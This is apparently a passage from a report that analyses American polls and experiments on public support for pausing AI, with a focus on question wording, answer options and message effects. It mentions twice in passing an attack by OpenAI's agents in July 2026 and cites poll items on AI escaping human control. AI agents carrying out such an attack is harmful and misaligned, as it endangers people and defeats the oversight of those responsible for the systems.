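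Quinnipiac University (2026) asked another question about pace and found that a slight majority thought AI had developed faster than they expected. That answer expresses surprise, so enthusiasts and critics could both give it.

Age differences also vary from poll to poll. In the Axios Harris poll, 91 per cent of baby boomers preferred the slower approach, compared with 74 per cent of Generation Z and 63 per cent of millennials. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, voters under 30 were more likely to choose caution than those aged 65 and over. Young adults may have become warier between the two polls, but the questions also differed. Fox News mentioned China in the rapid option, which may have attracted older voters.

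YouGov and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, each asked about a pause in 2023. Their wording differed from Verasight's, so the three results can't show whether support has grown.

### Change on repeated questions

Comparisons over time are more reliable when a pollster repeats the same question. The questions that pollsters have repeated in recent years are about worry, trust and regulation rather than a pause.

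Worry about the effects of AI rose modestly between April 2023 and the summer of 2024, then almost levelled off, according to surveys by Rethink Priorities. Its 2025 survey questioned about 5,600 adults between February and April. A randomly chosen respondent had a 59 per cent chance of being more worried than one from the April 2023 survey (50 per cent would mean no change), and a 51 per cent chance of being more worried than one from the summer of 2024.

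Respondents to the same surveys also rated their agreement with the statement that developers should accelerate AI to gain its benefits instead of focusing on its risks. On a scale from −3 to +3, average agreement was −0.3 in 2025, slightly higher than in 2024. The statement that AI poses a significant danger scored 1.2. The accelerationist position remained less popular, but the public was closer to neutral on it than the forced-choice results suggest.

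Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly rose gradually for two years, then fell from 31 per cent in 2025 to 27 per cent in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Worry and trust therefore rose together for a while. A person can trust her bank's chatbot a little more and also become more afraid of AI's effect on society.

Several other series moved towards caution in 2026:

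- The share of adults who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent to nearly 40 per cent in a year, according to Semafor, which reported on the same series of Gallup polls.
- Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69 per cent in April 2025 to 74 per cent in March 2026.
- The share who were angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026, as Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports.

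Smaller changes are harder to interpret. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 50 per cent a year earlier, which could be chance. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that the share who wanted more regulation rose from 65 per cent in early 2026 to 68 per cent in the summer. Most of its respondents took part in both surveys, so the rise is less likely to come from interviewing different people, but it is still small.

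Most of these polls were taken before the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The research on regret suggests that a bad outcome should make people more willing to intervene. A rough comparison shows no sign of that, since 65 per cent thought AI was moving too quickly in YouGov's poll before the attack and 64 per cent did in AP-NORC's poll after it. Repeating YouGov's question would be a better test.

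### Majorities that pull apart

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83 per cent of respondents called curing disease a good reason to develop expert-level AI, meaning autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across many tasks. Just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, so at minimum nearly half held both views.

Their answers can be consistent. People can think that cures are a good reason to build AI and that its dangers are a better reason to wait. They may also expect specialised medical tools to find the cures, as many pause advocates do. The survey did not ask how long a delay to medical progress they would accept for a given reduction in risk, so it can't show how they would settle the conflict. Bostrom's models depend on that trade-off.

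The benefit that matters most in those models was also less popular. Only 58 per cent called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Bostrom assumes people would value an extra 1,400 years of life very highly, but many Americans may not want to stop ageing, or may doubt that they would survive superhuman AI to enjoy the extra years.

Among the survey's respondents who worked in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach. At least a few of them must have supported both, though the two are hard to reconcile. People often agree with whatever a survey proposes, and asking them to rank the approaches would reduce that problem.

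The CBS respondents wanted to slow AI down, but most also thought the United States should develop it faster than China. Both could happen if China slowed down too, or if the United States were far enough ahead to slow down and keep its lead. But Pew Research Center (2026) found that Americans were three times as likely to say China was more advanced in AI as to say the United States was, although many were unsure. Someone who thinks China is already ahead can't expect the United States to overtake it if only the United States slows down.

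About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Respondents rated each goal separately and could call both important, so the figures don't show how many would give up a lead over China to reduce the risk of losing control.

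Many people also want more AI regulation but doubt the government's ability to provide it. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026, in which two thirds thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. About half trusted neither party to handle it. In the Fox News poll of January, 63 per cent lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI properly.

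This distrust could weaken support for an actual pause. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 national survey by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI and other minds. They treated slowing AI as mild regulation and banning it as strong regulation. People who trusted the government more, or who saw greater risks in AI, were more likely to support both. Verasight's question didn't specify who would impose the pause, so respondents could imagine an authority they trusted, which they couldn't do when judging a bill in Congress.

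### Reasons other than extinction

Support for slowing AI doesn't mean the public accepts the pause advocates' case about catastrophe. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65 per cent a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. A third saw a high risk of human extinction, which is a large share for such a grim view but only about half the share who say AI is moving too fast.

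Some worries about AI have little to do with what it can do. In another poll that RealClearPolling describes, 29 per cent chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, ahead of blackouts at 24 per cent and lost jobs at 21 per cent. If the government built more power stations, a voter worried about her electricity bill might drop her objection, but one who feared extinction would object more strongly, because the extra power would help AI companies train larger models.

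### Sponsors and samples

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so it has an interest in finding support for one. Before answering its poll, respondents read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". They also read that many AI researchers believe superhuman systems could follow expert-level ones within months or even weeks, a claim that might make a pause seem urgent.

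But Verasight, a survey company that paid for its own poll, found about as much support for a pause. The institute's stake may have made little difference to that result, though the two polls' questions differ too much to be sure. There is more reason for caution with Public Citizen's collection, because a campaign group can choose which polls to include, and with AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), because AIPI advocates AI regulation.

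How pollsters recruit respondents could affect results more for AI than for other subjects. NORC recruits its panel from a random sample of homes and interviews some members by telephone. YouGov surveys people who sign up to answer questions online, then weights the answers so that groups such as women and graduates have the right share of the total. Weighting by age and education does not correct for an unusual interest in technology among respondents. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, an immediate pause was one of the two approaches that people who had never used AI tools supported most, so an online panel with too few such people might underestimate support for a pause. However, YouGov and AP-NORC obtained almost the same result on the pace of AI despite using different methods.

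All of these polls are American. They don't measure whether people in China would support a pause, although a worldwide pause would need the Chinese government's agreement.

### Weakly held opinions

Most respondents in Verasight's poll did not feel strongly about a pause. While 36 per cent strongly favoured it and 5 per cent strongly opposed it, the other 59 per cent either chose a "somewhat" answer or weren't sure.

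Opinions on the pace of AI development can shift within a single interview. By 2024, America's New Majority Project, a Republican polling project, had asked people which AI policies they preferred. Only 19 per cent wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. After the pollsters raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, the share rose to 33 per cent, still a minority.

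AI may also have low salience, meaning that people have an opinion about it but seldom think about it. In the Rethink Priorities survey of early 2025, 56 per cent said they worried about AI only a little or not at all. By contrast, Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 77 per cent of voters in a Fox News poll of May 2026 thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. Concern may have grown between the two surveys, but the Fox News question also prompted voters to think about AI regulation. Voters can call AI rules urgent when asked and still choose a senator based on other issues, such as petrol prices.

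## How question wording changes the answers

The wording of a question can affect people's answers more when they hold an opinion weakly, as many Americans do about an AI pause. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, warn that survey results on AI depend heavily on how pollsters frame their questions, whom they sample and when. A pollster can also change a result without changing the framing, by offering different answer options or by comparing the same policy with a different alternative.

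### Forbidding and not allowing

In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. Forbidding the speeches means the same as not allowing them, but 75 per cent would not allow them and only 54 per cent would forbid them, according to *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*. Rugg thought the word "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious, as Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* explains.

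Rugg's figures suggest that about a fifth of people would have answered no to both questions. Omission bias could explain why they wouldn't forbid the speeches, since forbidding sounds like government action and not allowing sounds like inaction, but it doesn't explain why they would also refuse to allow them.

Holleman (2006) ran ten experiments on what people mean when they answer "yes" or "no" to questions about forbidding or allowing something (*The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*). The leading theory was that people with moderate opinions find both "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" too extreme. She found that this was only part of the explanation, because answers to "allow" questions also have a vaguer meaning. On her account, the wording changes how people turn an opinion into an answer, but not the opinion itself. A voter with mild worries about AI could therefore tell one pollster that the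 government shouldn't forbid training stronger models, and tell another that it shouldn't allow it.

Other researchers have found the same gap many times. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* describes a project that repeated 13 well-known psychology experiments with 6,344 participants. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) reports that the forbid–allow gap appeared in 36 replications in ten countries. Holleman's meta-analysis, *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010), covers the research since 1940. She found a large average effect, but its size varied so much between questions that there is no reason to expect Rugg's 21-point gap in a poll about AI.

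Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who confirmed Rugg's result, also tested a smaller change in wording. In 1974 they asked Americans whether a person who wanted to make a speech against religion should be allowed to speak, and 65.8 per cent said yes. When they asked whether he should be allowed "the freedom to speak", 71.7 per cent said yes. Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in eleven countries and found the effect in only five, all places where people value freedom especially highly.

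An American pollster might therefore win some support for AI companies by mentioning their freedom, but a strong alternative can easily outweigh that appeal. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 71 per cent of likely voters prioritised keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies, while only 17 per cent chose the other option, the "freedom to innovate".

The choice between "forbid" and "allow" can also affect how people respond to arguments. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments with 655 participants on subjects such as genetically modified organisms and barbecues in parks. Participants who considered whether to forbid something judged the arguments on both sides more evenly, and changed their opinions more, than those who considered whether to allow it. If this applies to AI, voters might be more open to persuasion in a referendum on forbidding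 stronger models than in one on allowing them.

### Agreement, question order and missing answers

The tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes can change a result considerably. Pew Research Center once found that 55 per cent of Americans agreed that the best way to ensure peace is through military strength. Only 33 per cent chose that statement when diplomacy was offered as the alternative.

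The AI Policy Institute's three most popular proposals took this agree-or-disagree form. Of its 1,007 respondents, 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 84 per cent agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. The second statement makes two claims, so neither answer fits a voter who accepts the risk but distrusts Congress. On the third proposal, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. The tendency to agree probably raised all three figures. But no more than 8 per cent disagreed with any of the proposals, so it is unlikely to have created the majorities.

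Earlier questions can affect answers as much as wording does. In 1948, only 37 per cent of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States. The share was 73 per cent among people who were first asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters, apparently because they wanted to be fair to both sides. When researchers repeated this in 36 samples, the effect was clear in the combined results but in only about a third of the individual samples. Asking first whether China should pause AI might similarly change answers about whether the United States should.

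A middle answer attracts people who would otherwise pick a side. Schuman and Presser found that offering one usually raised the share who chose it by 10 to 20 percentage points, with little effect on the balance between the other answers. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people in the summer of 2026 about new data centres in their area, 61 per cent opposed them, 14 per cent supported them and 25 per cent chose neither. Without the middle answer, reported opposition might have been about 80 per cent.

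Questions that give only one side's case are easy to criticise, so some pollsters add the other side's. Others wait for an answer and then present an argument against it. In past studies using this second method, a third to a half of respondents typically switched, according to *Taking Another Look at Counterarguments* (Marshall, 2018). Overall support changes by less than this when people switch in both directions. For example, if 60 per cent support a pause and 40 per cent oppose it, and a third of each group switches after hearing the case against its view, support falls only to about 53 per cent.

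### YouGov's split-ballot experiment

On 3 April 2023, soon after the Future of Life Institute published its open letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Respondents read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity", but read nothing about opponents' views.

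After complaints about this, YouGov tested the wording on 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April, randomly giving each person one of three versions. The first had no context, the second repeated the original wording, and the third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with "enormous social and economic benefits".

The table includes a similar poll that Rethink Priorities ran later that month. The last column leaves out people who were neutral or unsure.

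| Poll | What respondents read | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Signatories and their fears | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | No context | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Signatories and their fears | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Signatories and critics | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Some technology leaders for a pause, others against | 51% | 25% | 67% |

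The 57 per cent comes from YouGov's article, while Rethink Priorities cites it as 58.

YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect, but its experiment was too small to rule out a moderate one. About 333 people answered each version, so two versions could differ by seven percentage points by chance. In the sample, support was four points higher when the question cited the signatories, but the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about three points to a rise of about eleven. YouGov would have needed roughly 2,350 people per version for a good chance of detecting a four-point effect.

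The eight-point gap between the two YouGov polls is harder to attribute to chance, because the first poll had a very large sample and the 61 per cent in the second has a margin of error of about five points. Both polls apparently worded the pause question the same way, so something else probably changed.

The difference may be due to timing, since the first poll took place while the letter was fresh news, and by the second more people may have heard from its critics. The order of the questions may also explain it. In the first poll, respondents had just considered whether AI would become more intelligent than people. In the second, they had already rated nine possible causes of human extinction. AI ranked only fifth among their concerns, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. The comparison may have made AI seem less urgent, even though thinking about extinction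 might be expected to increase support for a pause.

The first poll also included non-citizens, but this can explain only part of the gap. Fewer than one in ten American adults are non-citizens, so even if all of them supported a pause, including them would raise support from 61 per cent to just under 65 per cent at most.

Question order made no visible difference to another result. In both polls, YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI would end the human race. The earlier questions were very different, but 46 per cent were at least somewhat concerned each time.

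Naming a danger may matter more. In the second poll, 43 per cent were concerned about the end of the human race when the question gave no cause, compared with 66 per cent when it named nuclear weapons as the cause. Extinction by nuclear weapons is one kind of extinction, so the general figure should have been at least as high. Pollsters might similarly find more support for a pause if they first describe a specific AI disaster.

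### Rethink Priorities' version

In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) describe Rethink Priorities' poll of 2,444 adults. They tried to make YouGov's question more neutral by saying that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without giving a number, and by including the view of other technology leaders. They also let respondents say they were neutral. In this poll, 51 per cent supported a pause, 25 per cent opposed it, 20 per cent were neutral and 4 per cent didn't know.

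Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral framing may explain the lower support. But in YouGov's experiment, adding the critics' view lowered support by only one point, so balance alone may not explain why support was nine points lower with their wording than with YouGov's balanced version.

The neutral answer doesn't fully explain the difference either. It probably attracted some people who would otherwise have supported a pause, but opponents could choose it too, so it should have reduced opposition. Yet opposition was five points higher than in YouGov's balanced version. The rest of the wording, a different online panel or chance could have contributed. To separate these causes, a pollster would have to draw one sample and randomly vary the argument and the answer options independently.

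Changing what a question covers can affect the answers much more. YouGov found that 44 per cent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, with no time limit. When Elsey and Moss asked about the next 50 years, 22 per cent thought it at least moderately likely, and 9 per cent thought so for the next ten years. These answers are consistent, because someone can expect a disaster in the distant future and feel safe for now.

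Elsey and Moss's results also differed from those of an earlier Monmouth University poll that asked whether AI would do more good or more harm. In Monmouth's poll, 46 per cent expected equal amounts of each, compared with 19 per cent in Elsey and Moss's. Elsey and Moss offered more degrees of good and harm, so respondents who leaned slightly one way did not have to choose "equal". Monmouth had also described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made it sound more frightening, and only 9 per cent of its respondents expected more good than harm.

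### When the alternative changes

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between pairs of policies. One policy was a ban, which would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than today's until research proved it safe. Another was guardrails, which would require companies to follow safety and security standards, including measures to stop AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control. A third was no regulation, which would hold only the users of AI responsible for illegal activity.

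| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on stronger AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Temporary ban on stronger AI | Guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Guardrails | No regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres without AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |

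Support for almost the same ban on stronger AI was three times as high when the alternative was no regulation. This looks like a dramatic framing effect, but voters with perfectly fixed preferences could produce it. Imagine 100 voters who rank the three policies like this:

| Ranking, from best to worst | Voters |
|---|---|
| Ban, guardrails, no regulation | 24 |
| Guardrails, ban, no regulation | 55 |
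| Guardrails, no regulation, ban | 12 |
| No regulation, guardrails, ban | 9 |

Seventy-nine of them prefer a ban to no regulation, including the 55 voters in the second row. But 76 prefer guardrails to a ban, and 91 prefer guardrails to no regulation. These figures exactly match the institute's results once the people who weren't sure are left out. Other sets of rankings could also fit, but this one shows that the results don't require any voter to be inconsistent.

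These results don't show a framing effect either, because the two versions of the question differed in one of the outcomes they offered. The data-centre questions also differed in this way, although the AI Policy Institute headed that result "The same ban, two framings" on its website. The guardrails in that question included job protections such as retraining, so some voters may have stopped supporting the ban because of those protections rather than AI safety.

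Which figure is more relevant depends on what a legislature can realistically pass, and neither alone shows how many people want a ban. The 63 per cent is more relevant if a senator has to vote on a temporary ban and no other AI law is likely, while the 21 per cent is more relevant if she could replace the ban with safety standards.

Two similar questions in the same survey got very different answers. While 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, only 21 per cent chose the temporary ban over guardrails. If the same people answered both questions, at least 48 per cent agreed with the statement and then chose guardrails. They may have thought that the guardrails would ensure control, or that AI could become more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. The first question also offered them no alternative.

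The AI Policy Institute's survey report says most of its policy questions present each option with its strongest objection. The three questions comparing a ban, guardrails and no regulation didn't do this. Voters read which dangers the guardrails would address, but not what the guardrails would cost companies or what a ban would delay. The ban was also listed second in one question and first in another, which could have affected the results slightly.

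The institute also says it tested some questions on split samples, but its published results give no separate sample sizes for these pairings, so the same voters probably answered all of them. If they did, an earlier choice could have influenced a later one.

The report lists eight "framings" of government oversight, with support ranging from 59 to 78 per cent. Support was lowest for government tests of national-security risks, in a question that gave arguments on both sides. It was highest for mandatory standards, in a question that compared them with having no regulation and included no objection to them. Proposals with support between these levels included a formal review before release and standards set by the government rather than companies. The results suggest that oversight is popular in many forms, but the 19-point range doesn't measure how much wording matters, because the questions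 also differed in the policy they proposed.

### Lives, cures and who has to act

No poll on an AI pause seems to have described the harm of delay in terms of lives lost or cures postponed. YouGov's third version mentioned lost benefits in general terms, and the objections to regulation in the AI Policy Institute's polling were about slower innovation, red tape, government control and competition with China. A voter could accept slower innovation without realising that opponents of a pause think it would leave patients to die.

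Many people would probably recognise that a pause could mean losing cures if a pollster raised it. In early 2026, 57 per cent of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's respondents expected AI to help medical research, and 16 per cent expected it to do harm there. But people often overlook what a choice makes them give up. In 39 experiments with about 14,000 participants, drawing attention to the alternatives people would give up changed decisions by an average of 0.22 standard deviations. Mentioning lost cures might therefore lower support for a pause, partly by informing people who had never thought of them.

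These polls also don't isolate who acts and what happens by default. YouGov's version without context mentioned neither researchers nor the government. The open letter in the other two versions called on researchers to pause, which sounds voluntary. The AI Policy Institute's ban would make building stronger AI illegal, so the state would act.

Elsey and Moss found one hint that answers may depend on who would act. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support regulating AI through a federal agency, but support for a pause didn't vary by party. One explanation Elsey and Moss offer is that people imagined researchers pausing voluntarily. But the two questions also proposed different policies, so we can't tell from them how the same person would respond if only the actor changed.

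### A pair of questions that would isolate the difference

A pollster could test the act–omission framing by giving both halves of a sample the same facts, and changing only what happens if Congress does nothing. Both versions would begin like this:

> AI companies are training a new generation of systems. If they continue, there is a 3 in 100 chance of an accident that kills 10 million people, and 100,000 patients with a serious disease will survive. If they stop for one year, the chance of the accident is 2 in 100, and those patients will die.

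Each half of the sample would then read one of these endings:

- **Stopping requires action:** "For procedural reasons, training will continue unless Congress votes. Should Congress vote to stop it for one year, or take no action?"
- **Continuing requires action:** "For procedural reasons, training will stop for one year unless Congress votes. Should Congress vote to let it continue, or take no action?"

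Training is already under way in both versions, so status quo bias can't explain a difference between them. The phrase "for procedural reasons" discourages respondents from treating the default as expert advice. The figures are invented to make the expected deaths equal, since a one-percentage-point difference in the chance of 10 million deaths is 100,000 expected deaths. Someone who only counts expected deaths has no reason to prefer either outcome, which gives the framing the best chance of affecting the answer.

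The pollster would compare the share who want training to stop in each version. If 40 per cent would vote to stop it in the first version but 50 per cent would let it stop in the second, people are more willing to allow a pause than to impose one. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,600 people per version.

A difference would not prove that anyone is irrational, since some people may agree with Foot about doing and allowing harm, and others may distrust Congress. The pollster could test for distrust by adding another pair in which a company's board makes the decision. The pollster could also show respondents both versions at the end and ask whether their answers should match, which would help separate people who hold a principle from those who hadn't noticed the similarity. Repeating the experiment with a scenario in which training has already been halted would measure status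 quo bias as well.

### Checks for reading a pause poll

- **What is the alternative?** A pause might be competing with safety standards, with no regulation or with nothing specific.
- **Who would impose it, and when would it end?** A voluntary six-month pause and a law that lasts until AI is proven safe are different policies.
- **What costs did respondents read about?** "Slower innovation" may not bring to mind a patient waiting for a drug.
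- **Could they choose a middle answer?** If one poll offered it and another didn't, compare the ratio of supporters to opponents as well as the percentages.
- **What came before the question?** The full questionnaire may reveal a description of AI or an earlier question about extinction.
- **Did random groups get different versions?** If so, look at the number of people in each group as well as the total sample.
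- **When did people answer?** Opposition to local data centres in the Annenberg surveys rose from 49 to 61 per cent in about four months, although the question stayed the same.

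## Experiments that expose people to arguments about AI

People usually form opinions about AI from material longer than a survey question, such as news articles and politicians' speeches. To measure the effect of this material, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, and usually include a control group that reads no argument.

### Three experiments with opposing messages

In May 2024, researchers surveyed about 3,000 American adults, first giving them all a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read a mock news article of about 400 words that predicted more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and personalised teaching. Another group read an article of similar length on the same subjects that warned of dangers, such as that students might never learn to write well. The researchers then asked participants what effects AI was likely to have, whether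 it should be developed further and how important federal regulation was.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) covers a narrower subject, AI's effect on energy use, in an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI saves energy, others read that its energy use rivals that of whole countries, and a control group read neither. Each message came from either a scientist or a journalist, and the choice of source made almost no difference.

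*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Three groups each read a different statement about AI and automation by an invented politician, and a control group read none. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two.

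The table shows how far the answers after each message differed from the control group's.

| Experiment | Question | Scale | Message about risks | Message about benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock articles | Will AI's effects on daily life be positive? | 1 to 7 | −0.80 | +0.40 |
| Mock articles | Support for developing AI further | 1 to 7 | −0.67 | +0.24 |
| Mock articles | Importance of federal regulation | 1 to 7 | +0.21 | No clear change |
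| Brodeur and colleagues | Will AI's effect on the environment be positive? | −100 to 100 | −29.4 | +20.5 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Support for more regulation of AI companies | −100 to 100 | +5.4 | −4.2 (could be chance) |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Support for subsidising AI heating and cooling systems | −100 to 100 | −6.3 | +15.4 |
| Battiston and colleagues | Should politicians intervene on AI and automation? | Per cent saying yes | +6.7 points | −2.6 points |

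If two in three readers moved down one point on a seven-point scale and the rest did not move, the average would fall by 0.67. A rise of 0.21 would require only about one reader in five moving up one point.

The mock-article results call for caution for two reasons. The published text gives the same pair of figures for support for development as for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that couldn't apply to the control group because it had no article to read. That may be why 1,330 people remained in the control group but only 829 and 877 in the other two. If the people removed were less interested in AI, comparisons with the control group are slightly biased. Comparing the two article groups with each other is safer because both faced the same rule. They ended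 up 0.91 points apart on support for development.

Shorter messages have had smaller effects. In a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, each message was a single sentence alongside an image. Support for developing AI was 58 per cent with no message, 59 per cent after a sentence about its benefits, and 55 per cent after a sentence warning of dangers as grave as the end of humanity.

None of these experiments asked participants about a pause. A 2023 study asked about a moratorium on AI after showing people videos and articles, but each survey had only 50 people and the samples were not representative. A percentage based on 50 people can be off by about 14 points by chance alone.

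### Whether risks move people more than benefits

Messages about risk usually changed people's answers more than optimistic ones. The mock article on dangers changed expectations about twice as much as the one on benefits, and it changed support for development nearly three times as much. The pessimistic politician also changed more minds about intervention than the optimistic one.

Bad news about one aspect of AI also affected people's views on others. People who had read only about AI's energy use became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, by 10.5 points on the 200-point scale, and less willing to use it themselves, by 9.3 points. Reading that AI saves energy changed neither answer.

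The mock article on dangers made readers agree more, by 0.31 points on the seven-point scale, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. The article on benefits had no clear effect on that view. This question is the closest to a pause of any in these three experiments, although it concerns releasing products rather than training models.

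But the opposing texts may not have been equally persuasive. Brodeur and colleagues point out that their positive text was about saving energy in buildings, while their negative text covered AI more generally. A vivid story about a child saved by AI might have been more persuasive than a dull list of dangers.

Good news also had a larger effect than bad news on some questions. It raised support for subsidies more than bad news lowered it, and it made people more interested in buying an AI-enabled thermostat, while bad news did not make them less interested.

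Even if people respond more strongly to harm, this doesn't necessarily help pause advocates. The experiments compared AI's harms with its benefits, but the claim that a pause would cause deaths is also about harm. Accelerationists might therefore persuade more people by describing patients who die during a delay than by praising future cures.

The Republican polling project's warning about China described the harm of going too slowly. Support for rapid development rose after respondents heard it, but the pollsters had no control group, so some respondents may have changed their answers to match what the pollsters seemed to want.

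### Why support for policies moves less

The negative message about energy lowered people's view of AI's environmental effects by 29 points but raised support for regulation by only 5. Even that rise is uncertain, because Brodeur and colleagues had planned to test for a change in only one direction, and a test for a change in either direction would put the result just outside the usual threshold for significance. They also report in their abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the combined result for the two positive messages could be due to chance.

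The mock article on benefits increased people's support for developing AI but did not clearly reduce their support for regulating it. People can hold both views, as when a patient wants AI to read her scans but also wants a regulator to check the software first. Accelerationists who convince people that AI will bring great benefits may therefore still have to convince them that it needs fewer rules.

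Support for regulation may have moved so little partly because many people already supported it. In the energy experiment, the control group's average was about 42 on a scale from −100 to 100. In the experiment with the invented politician, 64 per cent of the control group wanted politicians to intervene.

Messages also change support for a policy more when they closely match it. The positive text about energy-efficient buildings raised support for subsidising AI heating and cooling systems three quarters as much as it raised hopes for the environment. An article about the dangers of superintelligence might likewise change support for a pause on superintelligence more than these general articles changed support for regulation.

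Researchers also need to test an opposing message to interpret a rise in support for a policy. Battiston and colleagues let participants choose any number of policies from a list. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education policies. Participants may have chosen more policies because they had just been thinking about the subject. If the researchers had tested only the pessimistic statement, its argument would have seemed to cause the increase. However, people who read the pessimistic statement supported a tax on robots more than those who read the optimistic one.

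Participants could also say whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which matched the three statements. In the control group, 45 per cent were willing to sign one. The optimistic statement lowered this share by 3 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5. The pessimistic statement, which had most increased demand for political action, had no clear effect on willingness to sign.

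Only about 3 per cent of participants went on to sign a petition, and the researchers couldn't tell which statement each signer had read. Just over half of the signatures were for the balanced petition, 36 per cent for the pessimistic one and 12 per cent for the optimistic one.

### Extinction, jobs and bias

Campaigners who want to slow AI down have to choose which danger to talk about. Some critics say that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in total, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none.

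Headlines about existential risk strengthened the belief that AI is capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. The result was weaker when people answered on a ten-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. People thought these harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

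Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for AI governance and for a petition on responsible AI development, but their main article reports only the results on beliefs about risks and benefits. A stronger belief that AI could cause a catastrophe might lead to support for a pause, but these results don't show that it does.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) advises campaigners against talking about extinction. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. In October 2025, the team showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by contacting a representative. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk did worst overall, although they came fourth of the six themes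 among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show how many people each one persuades, if any. The headlines that Hoes and Gilardi tested changed beliefs about catastrophe, while the pessimistic politician's warning about jobs did not make people more willing to sign a petition. A campaigner choosing between the two themes would learn more from an experiment with a control group.

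She would also have to consider what people will demand once a message persuades them. The pessimistic statement made participants 12 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their views on political intervention. Someone worried about losing their job may be satisfied with a robot tax or a retraining course, neither of which would stop a company from training a more powerful model.

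Other advocates want the public to think less about AI taking over. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is a guide for groups concerned mainly with bias and inequality. It recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, and adding that AI is not conscious in the way humans are. In interviews and focus groups, people who had thought AI might take over seemed reassured by this explanation.

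If the description became common, it might reduce support for a pause, but it isn't a good reason to feel reassured. An AI system can be dangerous whether or not it is conscious, as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents showed.

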